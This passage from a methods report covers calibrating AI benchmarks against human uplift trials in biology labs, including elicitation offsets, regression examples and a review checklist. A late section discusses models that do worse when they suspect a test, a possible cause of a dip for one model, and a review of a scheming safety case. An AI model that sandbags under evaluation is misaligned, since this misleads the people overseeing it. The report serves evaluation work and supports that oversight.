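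Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people alone, the model alone and people with the model on the same tasks. In a calibration, the last two groups form a bridging run between an unaided model and an assisted user. They also suggest varying the users' training, the scaffold and the computing budget where possible, which would show whether a low score comes from the model or from how people used it.

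They also propose predicting the uplift from new models with a regression on benchmark scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and alarming forecasts. Their initial formula has no term for elicitation, so it is safe to use only if the benchmark runs stay comparable.

Having people take the benchmark with the model's help still doesn't test laboratory work. Someone who learns to ask the model better questions may still fail to notice that a culture is contaminated, and so never ask about it. Rerunning the benchmark this way can bring the use of the model closer to its use in the high-fidelity study, but only the study itself can measure the effect of practical skill.

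### Retired models

NCES could reprint the 2015 questions in 2017, but evaluators can't rerun a benchmark on a model its developer has withdrawn. Meng and colleagues had already found gaps in METR's data that couldn't be filled for this reason. A missing benchmark run that would have cost a few hundred dollars can then make an anchor worth millions much harder to use.

It is therefore safest to do bridging runs while the anchor study is under way, using the same version of the model. If the evaluator doesn't yet know the target conditions, a run with a large token budget and full transcripts lets them estimate performance at smaller budgets later. They still can't use it to determine how the model would have performed with a scaffold or tool that wasn't tried.

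Developers could keep anchored models available to evaluators after public access ends. Evaluators could also include a model with downloadable weights in the calibration, so that they can keep a copy and test it in every new scaffold. However, this model may be weaker than the others, and its gains from better elicitation may not predict theirs well.

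## Adjusting for elicitation in the statistical model

When a developer has withdrawn a model or a trial is too expensive to repeat, differences in elicitation stay in the data. The evaluator can still add elicitation to the fitted equation as a second explanatory variable. But calibrations usually have only a handful of anchors, so most of the correction has to come from outside information.

### Five anchors under two conditions

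Suppose five models have both a benchmark score and an anchor result. All five took the benchmark under the same conditions, and their scores X run from 1 to 5, in logits above a weak reference model as before. The first three anchor studies gave participants a chat window. By the last two, the organisers had switched to agents with good tools. Let E be 0 for the chat-window studies and 1 for the agent studies, and let the true relation be

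Y = −4 + X + E

| Proxy score X | Elicitation E | Anchor result Y | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 88% |

An evaluator who ignores E and fits a straight line gets Y = −4.5 + 1.3X. The slope is too steep because the stronger models also had the better-elicited studies, as the omitted-variable formula predicts. The error is hard to see from the fit because the line accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in Y.

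A new model now scores 2.5, and the safety claim is about people with agents. The line predicts log-odds of −1.25, or a 22 per cent success rate, but the true value is −0.5, or 38 per cent. The prediction is also wrong for people with chat windows, whose true rate is 18 per cent. For agent users, the line is too low below X = 5, correct at 5, and too high above it. It therefore understates the risk from weaker models, which are the ones developers most want to argue lack the capability.

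Adding E to the regression recovers the true equation exactly, but only because these results contain no noise. In real data, the slope would be harder to estimate because X and E rise together. Their squared correlation, r², is 0.75, which multiplies the variance of the estimated slope by 1 / (1 − r²), or four, compared with a design in which they were uncorrelated. Fitting three coefficients to five points also leaves only two residual degrees of freedom, so a 95 per cent interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of the usual two.

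If the anchor results scatter around the true relation by about 0.3 logits, the slope is 1 ± 0.8 and the effect of elicitation is 1 ± 2.4. The evaluator couldn't rule out that the agents had no effect, or even that they lowered the success rate. The predicted success rate for the new model would range from 6 to 85 per cent. A scatter of 0.3 logits is also optimistic, because a trial in which 8 of 80 people succeed has a sampling error of nearly 0.4 logits.

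Repeating the anchor study at X = 3 with agents cuts the variance factor from 4 to 2.5 and adds a degree of freedom. The estimated effect of elicitation is then 1 ± 1.2, and the prediction ranges from 14 to 69 per cent. Repeating the weakest model's study with agents would cut the factor to 1.25, and repeating the strongest model's study with a chat window would cut it to about 1.4. Both separate elicitation from capability more than a repeat in the middle does. But a repeat on the weakest model is informative about the new model only if agents help equally at every level of capability, and the oldest models are the most likely to be unavailable.

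These calculations treat the repeated study as an independent data point. But two studies of the same model share its quirks, so the comparison between conditions is probably more precise than the figures suggest, and the repeated study adds less information about the slope.

A crossed experiment, such as the one in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), avoids the correlation, but few people could afford to run one with laboratory trials.

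### Choosing a variable

A high/low indicator is the simplest way to code elicitation, but there are others.

| Coding | Main assumption | Coefficients to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| High/low indicator | Studies with the same label gave the same help | 1 |
| Levels scored 0, 1, 2 | Each step up has the same effect | 1 |
| A separate indicator for each level above the lowest | Studies at the same level gave the same help | 2 for three levels |
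| Base-10 logarithm of the token limit | Each tenfold increase has the same effect | 1 |
| Offset measured elsewhere | The measurement applies to this model and this test | 0 |

A label such as "high" can describe different levels of elicitation in different studies. Starace notes that METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in their time-horizon work, and less on the rest. An evaluator might reasonably label elicitation high for those two models and low for the others. But METR's lighter effort could be better than another group's best, so the labels are comparable across studies only if one person assigns them all using the same written rule.

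Scoring ordered levels of elicitation as 0, 1 and 2 has a similar weakness, because it assumes that each step has the same effect. In their audit of ComtradeBench, Zhang and colleagues also tried a middle level between the standard scaffold and leaving every decision to the model. At this level, the scaffold collects the pages and writes the file, while the model decides only whether to retry or skip after an error. The models never chose to skip in 120 episodes, so the middle level offered almost no information about their judgement. There is no reason to think that the steps on either side of it have equal effects.

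The token limit is usually a better variable than the number of tokens the model used. A stuck model may use its whole budget, so heavy use can correlate with failure even when extra tokens help. If the benchmark runs have performance curves, the evaluator can read every score at the same budget and doesn't need a coefficient. The logarithmic coding also fails on tests like HealthBench, where a longer run hardly raises the score.

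Reasoning effort could be modeled as part of either capability or elicitation. Hardy and colleagues treat GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two different models, which makes reasoning part of capability. A calibration can do the same if the proxy and the anchor used the same setting. If the benchmark ran at high effort and the trial's participants left reasoning off, the two results come from different models under this definition and can't be paired.

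Each calibration point also has two sets of conditions, one for the benchmark and one for the anchor study, and their coefficients should have opposite signs. Better elicitation in the anchor study raises Y for a given X, while better elicitation on the benchmark lowers it, because a weaker model can then reach the same score. If an organisation improves elicitation in both, the effects can cancel, and a single "elicitation" variable may get a coefficient near zero even though both improvements were large. The evaluator should enter the two as separate variables, or enter their difference if a logit on the benchmark corresponds to a logit in the anchor study.

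### Why a single effort score misleads

Grading each study's overall elicitation effort from 1 to 10 adds only one variable to the regression, which helps with so few anchors, but it can hide differences that affect performance on a given task. Suppose one study gave its model excellent tools and few tokens, another gave its model poor tools and many tokens, and both got a 5. The first might draw out far more capability on a task that depends on searching databases, but the regression would treat the two studies' elicitation as equal.

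In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor don't combine the components of their gap measure into an overall figure, leaving the weighting to the reader.

Spending is no better as a measure of effort. In Starace's GAIA experiment, the cheapest combination of model and scaffold was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the planner-then-executor scaffold. An effort score based on spending would have ranked it lowest, although it was the most accurate on the harder questions.

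*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is the most serious attempt to measure techniques in a common unit. It uses "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute a model would need to do equally well without the technique. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy picked the best. The pair beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

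This unit would be convenient for calibration because it puts elicitation and capability on the same scale, but the estimated gain from the same technique varies enormously between benchmarks. For a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text, the estimated gain was 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 5 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. When the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the estimates rose to 1.2 million and 6. Davidson and colleagues found some of these estimates implausibly high. A huge gain may only mean that extra training compute barely improves scores on that benchmark.

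The estimates come from results in other people's papers, not controlled experiments, and the gains from several techniques probably don't simply multiply. For agents the measure can fail completely, since a model without a browser can't browse the web however large it is. This problem matters more now than in 2023, because agents do much of the work evaluators care about.

A named contrast between two set-ups, such as a chat window and a particular agent with specified tools, is safer than an elicitation score. The two set-ups differ in many ways, but a bridging run can measure the combined effect of those differences. The resulting offset applies to studies that used either set-up, and the evaluator has to treat any third set-up as unmeasured.

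### When the effect depends on capability

If agents help strong models more than weak ones, a constant E coefficient is wrong, and the equation needs an interaction:

Y = α + βX + γE + ηXE

Here η (eta) is the change in the effect of elicitation for each extra logit of proxy score. In the five-anchor example, the model now has four coefficients to fit to five points. It fits a separate line to the two agent studies, which passes exactly through both, and the evaluator has to extend that line from scores of 4 and 5 down to 2.5. With a scatter of 0.3 logits, the prediction has a standard error of about 0.9 logits and one degree of freedom, so the 95 per cent interval covers almost every success rate.

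The evaluator therefore has to decide about the interaction from other data. Starace's experiment found a clear one between model and scaffold. *Agent psychometrics* seems to point the other way. Its formula adds a model's ability to a scaffold's, and giving each model its own sensitivity to the scaffold as well made no difference to the AUC, which was 0.939 either way. (AUC is the chance that a successful run gets a higher predicted probability than a failed one.)

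That is weak evidence against an interaction, because AUC barely changes with the formula. Using the larger of the two abilities instead of their sum, which is a very different theory of how scaffolds work, still gave an AUC of 0.937. AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, whereas a calibration needs the probabilities themselves.

In the same study, the researchers predicted the ability of 30 combinations of model and scaffold that they had left out of the fit, using other runs of the same models and scaffolds. The predictions were off by 0.79 logits on average. Testing a combination directly on about ten randomly chosen tasks gave the same accuracy. This costs very little, so an evaluator who can still run the model should do it before relying on an additive formula. The researchers also warn that additivity may fail as more companies train models together with specialised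 scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues' statistical model is a compromise between one effect for all models and a free coefficient for each. Every pairing of model and scaffold has its own deviation, but all the deviations come from one distribution, whose spread the analysis estimates. A calibration built this way would have an average offset and an estimate of how far individual models typically depart from it. A new model without a bridging run would get the average offset, with the spread added to its uncertainty. However, estimating the spread takes a lot of data. The study's lowest figure for agreement between scaffolds, 0.15, has a 95 per cent interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

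An interaction matters most when the evaluator measured the offset on models unlike the new one. In the earlier plan with five anchored models, the agent's gain on the benchmark rose from 0.5 logits for the weakest model to 1.0 for the strongest. Applying the strongest model's gain to a weak new model would make the correction twice as large as it should be. If the bridging runs include models similar to the new one, the evaluator can use the gain measured on those models.

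### Fixing the offset or giving it a prior

The easiest way to use outside knowledge is to treat the offset as known. In the example, the evaluator subtracts 1 from the two agent results, fits a line to the proxy score alone, and adds 1 back when predicting for agent users. The regression then has only two coefficients to estimate, and the predicted range for the new model narrows from 6–85 per cent to 17–64 per cent. This range doesn't account for uncertainty about the offset, so the evaluator should repeat the fit with other offset values.

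| Assumed offset in logits | Fitted slope | Predicted success rate with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 29% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 47% |
| 2.0 | 0.70 | 56% |

For an assumed offset o, the predicted logit is −1.25 + 0.75o. The prediction rises by less than the offset because the agent studies had already raised the uncorrected line slightly. The repeated trial in the bridging plan estimated the gain from an agent at 1.1 logits, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.0. Across that interval, the central prediction rises from 25 to 56 per cent.

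A Bayesian analysis does this in one step by giving the offset a prior distribution. Suppose the evaluator chooses a normal prior with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, based on bridging runs and published scaffold experiments. The five anchors alone imply an offset of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.55. Weighting the prior mean and the anchor estimate by their inverse variances gives an offset of about 0.7 and a prediction of 32 or 33 per cent.

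The prior supplies 77 per cent of the weight in that average, but a reader who sees only the final figure could easily think the anchors determined it. The prediction falls to 25 per cent if the prior's mean is 0 and rises to about 40 per cent if the mean is 1.2, so an honest report gives both of these figures alongside the original.

Priors centred on zero are especially suspect. Analysts often use them as a cautious default because they keep unstable estimates from becoming extreme. In this example, however, such a prior pulls the prediction towards 22 per cent, which favours anyone who wants to show that the model is safe. The evaluator should also choose the prior before seeing the new model's score.

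The width of the prior should reflect how much results vary when the set-up changes. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates this variation on a small budget by treating each prompt template or configuration as one draw from a population. This method could help account for unrecorded differences between two similar set-ups, but it wouldn't give the mean offset between a chat window and an agent, which differ by design.

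The analysis so far uses ordinary regression on logits, which is a rough approximation when few people succeed. In an 80-person trial, about four people would succeed with the weakest model in the example, and one more or fewer would move its result by roughly a quarter of a logit. Hardy and colleagues model successes and failures directly, because the usual approximations are especially misleading near 0 and 100 per cent. A calibration with real trial counts should do that too. The offset enters the equation as before.

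### The offset at which the conclusion changes

People will disagree about the prior, so it helps to report how large an offset would overturn the conclusion. Suppose the evaluator tolerates any success rate below 30 per cent, which is −0.85 in logits. Setting −1.25 + 0.75o equal to −0.85 gives an offset of 0.54.

The report could then state that the new model stays under the limit only if agents added less than 0.54 logits in the anchor studies, and that a repeated trial measured 1.1 logits, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.0. Readers could then judge the claim without redoing the analysis. They can accept it if they think agents hardly help in a laboratory, but should reject it if they trust the trial.

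For any straight-line calibration of this kind, the critical offset is

o* = (L − P) / (1 − e)

where L is the limit in logits, P is the prediction with no offset, and e is the value that a straight-line fit of E on X gives at the new model's score. Here e is 0.25. For a model scoring 5, e would be 1 and the formula would have no solution, because the prediction for agent users at that score doesn't depend on the offset.

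The evaluator should repeat the calculation for the top of the predicted range, because the central prediction alone can be falsely reassuring. With a more generous limit of 50 per cent, the central prediction exceeds the limit once the offset passes 1.67 logits, but the top of the 95 per cent range, still assuming a scatter of 0.3 logits, exceeds it once the offset passes 0.26 logits.

### Carrying an offset from the benchmark to the anchor

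Most measured offsets come from benchmarks, because bridging runs on them are cheap. But the correction in the example applies to the anchor studies, where the same change of set-up may have a quite different effect.

Better elicitation can produce a larger gain on a full attack than on a benchmark of single steps. Suppose an attack requires ten steps in a row and a model completes each step 80 per cent of the time, so it completes the whole attack 11 per cent of the time. A better scaffold that adds half a logit per step raises the success rate to 87 per cent for each step and 24 per cent for the whole attack. The gain on the whole attack is about one logit, twice what the benchmark would show.

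The gain in overall success can also be smaller than the gain in advice quality. Suppose a novice gets good advice half the time, 30 per cent of people with good advice succeed in the lab, and nobody succeeds without it. The overall success rate is 15 per cent. If a tool raises the chance of good advice by one logit, to 73 per cent, the overall success rate rises only to 22 per cent, a gain of less than half a logit.

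*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al.) makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast is fitted to 17 models, all run in one simple scaffold with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high forecast also uses the best results on public leaderboards. Both use a model's release date to predict its rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, and then use that rating to predict its benchmark score.

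| | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, measured | 33% | 62.2% | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% | 1.7 |
| Cybench, forecast for January 2026 | 55% | 66% | 0.5 |

An evaluator who applied the software benchmark's offset to the hacking benchmark, Cybench, would have overcorrected by more than a logit. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put much less work into eliciting performance on it. If so, the offset depends on how much elicitation work people have done on a benchmark as well as on its tasks, and it could grow even if the models don't change.

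The high-elicitation group mixes several conditions. The scaffold almost always differs from one data point to the next, and the fit also includes the simple-scaffold runs, which probably makes the gap between the low and high forecasts look smaller than it is. Keeping the two forecasts separate was still a good decision. On SWE-Bench Verified, the low forecast reached 90 per cent in January 2028 and the high one around March 2026, and a single blended trend would have hidden that difference of almost two years. Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model that *Frontier Lag* uses as a reference point, scored 80.8 per cent, which is between the two forecasts for January 2026 but much closer to the high one.

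To apply a benchmark offset to the anchors, the evaluator can multiply it by a transfer factor and vary that too. A factor of 1 means the whole gain from elicitation carries over, and a factor of 0 means none does. If the bridging runs found a gain of 1.0 logit on the benchmark, the claim that the new model stays under 30 per cent holds only if the factor is below 0.54. The ten-step attack shows that factors above 1 are possible, so the evaluator should include them in the range.

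### Ranks hold up better than scores

An evaluator who doubts every available offset might settle for showing that the new model ranks below an older one whose anchor result was acceptable. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives some support for relying on ranks. It tests whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks can replace the full set, using eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

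When Ndzomga held out all the agents that used one scaffold and chose the tasks from the other agents' results, the predicted ranking of the held-out agents correlated at 0.92 with their true ranking. The predicted scores explained only 65 per cent of the variation in the true scores, compared with 90 per cent when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time. On one web-browsing benchmark, the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

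If a new scaffold raises every score by 10 points (a shift in intercept) or widens the gaps between models by a fifth (a change in slope), the models stay in the same order, but a calibration formula fitted to the old scores no longer gives the right numbers.

The change of scaffold may not fully explain the poor score prediction. Prediction was even worse, at 54 per cent, when Ndzomga split the agents at random without deliberately changing the scaffold. These figures also use the task-selection method that worked best on each benchmark, and seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds.

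The study also compares a subset of tasks with the full benchmark for the same agent in the same scaffold. It doesn't test whether models keep their ranking in a different scaffold, and Hardy and colleagues found that on some benchmarks they often don't. Both results can hold, because a subset can predict full-benchmark results very well even if both would rank the models differently in another scaffold.

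Ndzomga advises against using the shortened tests for claims about absolute capability, and a limit on the success rate is such a claim. A ranking can support a narrower argument. If the new model scores below an older, anchored model in several scaffolds, including the one closest to the target conditions, it is probably no more capable than the older model at those tasks. The evaluator still has to show that the older model's anchor result was acceptable under the target conditions.

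## What follows from calibrating against under-elicited anchors

Ranking a new model below an older one offers little protection if the older model's anchor study under-elicited its capabilities, and a fitted line has the same weakness. The data may not reveal the problem, because the points can lie neatly on a misplaced line if every study under-elicits in a consistent way.

### How the harm threshold moves

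Suppose, for illustration, that the true relation under the target conditions is Y = −4 + θ, and the evaluator has set a harm threshold of −1 logit, or 27 per cent success. A model reaches that threshold at θ = 3. To isolate the effect of the anchors, assume that the benchmark has no shortfall, so X = θ.

If every anchor falls short by 1 logit, the fitted line is Y = −5 + X, which reaches −1 only at a score of 4. If every anchor falls short by half of the model's capability, the line is Y = −4 + 0.5X, and the threshold score moves to 6.

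| Capability θ | True success rate | Predicted, constant shortfall | Predicted, proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| 3.5 | 38% | 18% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| 5 | 73% | 50% | 18% |
| 6 | 88% | 73% | 27% |

A model at θ = 3.5 is well over the limit, but an evaluator using either line would clear it. The evaluator gets no warning until the true success rate reaches 50 per cent with the constant shortfall, or 88 per cent with the proportional one. If the best models gained one logit of capability a year, these warnings would come one year and three years late, respectively.

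A constant shortfall c moves the threshold up by c / b. A proportional shortfall kθ moves it from (L − a) / b to (L − a) / (b − k), where L is the limit in logits. As k approaches b, the threshold grows without bound. This could happen if participants asked every model the same elementary questions and all the models could answer them. The success rate would then be the same for every model, so no benchmark score would predict danger.

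It isn't obvious which pattern is more realistic. A stronger model knows more that an untrained user never thinks to ask about, which would make the shortfall grow, but it may also cope better with clumsy questions, which would shrink it. The quality of the fit can't distinguish the two patterns, because in this noiseless example both lines pass exactly through their anchors.

### Why more anchors of the same kind don't help

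Suppose an evaluator has four anchors with an average capability of 3, each under-elicited by 1 logit, and the results also scatter by 1.2 logits for other reasons. If the evaluator treats that scatter as known, the predicted success rate for a model at θ = 3 is 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 30. The top of the interval is above the limit of 27 per cent, so a careful evaluator would not clear the model.

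With sixteen anchors of the same kind, the prediction is still 12 per cent, but the interval runs from 7 to 20, so the evaluator now clears a model that is exactly at the limit. The extra studies reduced the scatter but not the shortfall, which made the evaluator wrongly confident about a model it had been right to doubt.

Survey statisticians call this the Big Data Paradox. Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* gives the example of about 2.3 million Americans who reported whether they would vote for Donald Trump. Because willingness to respond was very slightly related to the answer, their average was no more accurate than that of a random sample of about 400 people. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that if the bias and the sampled share of the population stay the same, the error measured in standard errors rises with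 the square root of the sample size. The calibration example follows the same rule, since quadrupling the anchors from four to sixteen doubles the distance between the truth and the prediction from 1.7 standard errors to 3.3.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes two surveys, each with more than 10,000 respondents, that persistently overestimated vaccination. An Axios-Ipsos poll had much wider intervals but was more accurate, apparently because its data collection was less biased. The researchers could detect these errors because they had official vaccination counts to compare against. A calibration against under-elicited anchors has no such check until someone runs a better-elicited study.

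Agreement among experts can mislead in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasts of biological risk converged after respondents learned the laboratory trial's result and saw one another's forecasts. If the trial under-elicited AI capabilities, they all updated on the same underestimate.

One anchor measured under the target conditions, on a model that already has an under-elicited anchor, would help more than a dozen more under-elicited anchors. It would be noisy, but comparing the two anchors would give an estimate of how much the difference in elicitation changes the result, which is the missing quantity.

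### Null trials as floors and ceilings

A null trial is one that finds no clear effect. People can read it as a ceiling ("AI doesn't help much with this") or as a floor ("these participants got little help, and better-equipped people might get more"). The right reading depends on which users you are asking about.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in their trial and concluded that AI access probably didn't raise success on a typical task by more than a factor of 2.6. That upper bound accounts for chance differences between participants and tasks, but it applies only to similar people using mid-2025 models in a similar way. It doesn't account for better prompting or an agent with DNA software.

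For people with such advantages, the assisted group's success rate is closer to a floor, but only for the laboratory tasks in the trial, not for a whole attack. Staff supplied a stocked laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory studies can overestimate uplift for this reason, or because the stand-in task is too easy. Such studies can also underestimate uplift, since real attackers may have more time and determination.

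A null result from a clinical trial is reliable only if the trial had *assay sensitivity*. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines this as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference demonstrates that ability, but a trial that looked for a difference and found none generally contains no direct evidence of it. The FDA's list of possible causes of low sensitivity includes patients who don't take the treatment and patients who respond poorly to it. The counterparts in an AI trial are participants who hardly use the model and participants who can't act on its advice.

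Low sensitivity helps a developer who cites a null result as evidence of safety, whereas in an ordinary drug trial it keeps the company from showing that its drug works. The closest medical parallel is a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, where a badly run study can make a useless drug look adequate. SecureBio describes the equivalent mistake as reading a result as "no risk" when it should be read as "this design can't see the risk".

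The laboratory trial could detect some effects. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 per cent of the assisted group grew cells successfully, compared with 63 per cent of the others, a statistically significant difference. The assisted group as a whole also finished that task about six days sooner. This evidence is modest because participants chose how many sessions to attend after the trial started, and the attendance comparison was one of several. There is no similar sign that the trial could have detected a moderate effect on the full sequence of core tasks, which nine people in total completed.

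A later reanalysis also weakens the ceiling reading. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA-assembly task, 60 of the 77 people in the assisted group had requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct, but only 12 people completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

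The notebooks show that many participants had requested several DNA fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants used wrong fragments and another 4 used the wrong method. That left only 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, so the success rate there may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56).

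If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and had then succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That would raise the assisted group's completion rate from 16 to 32 per cent, a difference of about 0.9 logits. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at laboratory work. How much of the difference counts as anchor shortfall depends on whether the target attackers would have had tools that caught the errors. Still, the estimate is close to the constant 1-logit shortfall in the example, so a gap of that size is plausible.

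### When unskilled users are the right anchor

None of this counts against a novice trial if the claim is about novices, because the anchor shortfall is then zero. Replacing the participants with trained engineers would answer a different question and exaggerate the risk. An unskilled attacker would also ask bad questions, ignore advice and not think to send photographs. Unskilled people also far outnumber experts, so even a small rise in their success rate could matter. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), considers the trial's baseline for novices a real achievement, as this had been a major point of disagreement.

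This defence is sound on the day of the trial. How long it stays sound depends on how quickly novices' results improve. If P is the predicted success rate in logits and novices gain r logits a year from experience and better tools, the prediction reaches the limit after

(L − P) / r years

With invented values of L = −1, P = −2 and r = 0.5, that is two years. If the top of the predicted range is −1.25, a cautious evaluator has six months. Some of that time passes before anyone can use the result. Companies launched four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running, and its results appeared almost six months after it ended.

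Better tools can improve novices' results even if the novices have learned nothing. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a biology-specific system introduced after their trial, and expect it to make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences and writing protocols. According to the METR post, outside developers may need months to build such tools around a new model. So even if a trial run just after a model's release fairly tests what novices can do at the time, it may be a poor guide to what novices can do the following year.

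Models may also become less sensitive to bad prompts, which can make the calibration wrong even if the users and their tools stay the same. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models were much less robust to low-quality prompts than 2026 models, and made several consequential mistakes that the newer models no longer make. Suppose that clumsy prompting lowered the older models' performance by 1 logit compared with well-written benchmark questions, but lowers a new model's by only 0.2. The novice trials gave the line Y = −5 + X, which was correct for novices using the older models. For a new model scoring 3.5, it predicts 18 per cent, but the true rate for the same novices is 33 per cent.

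Availability matters as much as skill. If a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten its safeguards when a later trial finds more uplift. The METR post proposes new trials about every six months to check the benchmarks used in between, but only where a release is meaningfully reversible and a few months of extra risk would be tolerable. A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so a claim about such a model also has to cover tools developed in later years, which a trial with this year's novices can't do.

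### Anchors that draw out too much

Anchors can also be over-elicited relative to the target. Participants might get a model without safeguards when real users would face refusals, or an expert coach whom no attacker would have. If over-elicitation raises the anchors by 1 logit, the fitted line in the example becomes Y = −3 + X and the threshold falls to 2. A model at θ = 2.5 has a true success rate of 18 per cent, but the evaluator predicts 38 per cent and raises a false alarm.

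SecureBio considers missing a danger in biology far worse than raising a false alarm, so this error is on the safer side. But a false alarm might still lead a developer to delay a useful model or add filters that refuse legitimate questions from scientists. After several false alarms, people may also stop believing the predictions.

Testing a model without safeguards overstates what attackers could get from it only if they have to use the company's protected service, and even then the size of the overstatement is uncertain. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards, which suggests that removing them would have changed little. However, this figure is self-reported and reflects the safeguards of the time, and newer filters may be harder to get around.

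An evaluator can avoid the difficulty by running the anchor without safeguards and separately measuring how much the safeguards reduce success. The two results then support one claim about the model and another about the protected product.

Over-elicited anchors are also useful for inability claims. If people fail even with more help than any attacker would have, attackers will probably fail too. In the example, any model below θ = 2 stays under the limit even on the line that is too high, so a reviewer can clear it without knowing how much too high the line is.

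Many studies differ from the target in some ways that raise measured capability and in others that lower it. In the laboratory trial, the models had no safety classifiers and the laboratory was ready to use, but the participants had little training and no agents. Nobody has measured whether these differences cancel out for a given class of attacker, so a reviewer shouldn't assume they do.

### Models that perform differently under test

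Some shortfalls remain even when the benchmark run and the anchor study match on every recorded condition. If a model does worse when it suspects a test, and loses w logits in both, the two results agree and the calibration looks sound (taking b = 1). The prediction for actual use is still w logits too low, because the new model's benchmark score is low by that amount. Bridging runs don't reveal the loss because they are also tests.

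If only the newest models react to tests, the shortfall appears partway through the series and can look like a real fall in capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises the possibility that a dip in uplift estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 may come from the model recognising the trial. The dip alone can't show whether this happened, so evidence about w has to come from outside the calibration, for instance from comparing how the model behaves in tests and in ordinary use. Without such evidence, the reviewer should state in the claim that w is assumed to be zero.

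### A procedure for reviewers

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's published argument that its models could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals of their own. The review found an incomplete top-level claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail. Two reviewers each took a separate branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every element, and then criticised each other's work. A calibration is short enough to review in the same way.

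1. **Read the claim before the data.** It should specify the attacker, the equipment, the task, the limit and the period covered. If any of these is missing, send the claim back, because nobody can judge an anchor against an undefined target.
2. **Compare every anchor with that target**, using the record of conditions, and mark it as below, on or above. Treat unknown entries as below.
3. **List what could make the line wrong.** Candidates include a shared shortfall, a shortfall that grows with capability, tools that appeared after the anchors, and a model that behaves differently under test. The developer should answer each in writing.
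4. **Ask what a null trial could have detected.** The answer should include its statistical power and some sign that effective help would have shown up.
5. **Decide what the prediction can support**, as in the table below.

| Anchors compared with the target | Prediction under the limit | Prediction over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below | Reject as proof of inability, accept as a lower bound | Accept the warning, since better elicitation would raise the figure |
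| On | Accept as an estimate, with an expiry date | Accept the warning |
| Above | Accept as evidence of inability | Treat as a provisional alarm and measure the excess |
| Mixed or unknown | Reject until someone measures the net effect | Treat as a provisional alarm |

These verdicts apply to the whole predicted range, so "under the limit" means the top of the range is under it. A lower bound also has sampling error, because a few lucky participants can make even a weakly elicited result too high.

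A reviewer should demand a new anchor when the critical offset from the sensitivity analysis shows that a plausible shortfall would reverse the conclusion. The same applies when the new model is stronger than every anchored one, when the target attackers have gained a new kind of tool, or when the developer plans to release the weights. Before asking for a full trial, the reviewer can request a cheaper check based on SecureBio's idea of matching participants' failures to benchmark tasks. The evaluator gives the new model the questions on which the old model misled people. If the new model answers them correctly, the old line probably underestimates it.

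Meeting this demand can cost about as much as developing a benchmark. The METR post puts the laboratory trial's cost at $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of developing the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Staff time is the harder constraint, since the trial took four people more than a year. If the release can't be delayed that long, the claim has to be narrower.

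The new trial should give one group the equipment that the target attackers would have, and another group help that ought to work, such as a tested protocol or a human coach. If the second group does no better than people with only the internet, the trial probably couldn't have detected useful help from AI either. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends outcome measures that capture how AI changes people's behaviour, instead of a single yes-or-no test for uplift.

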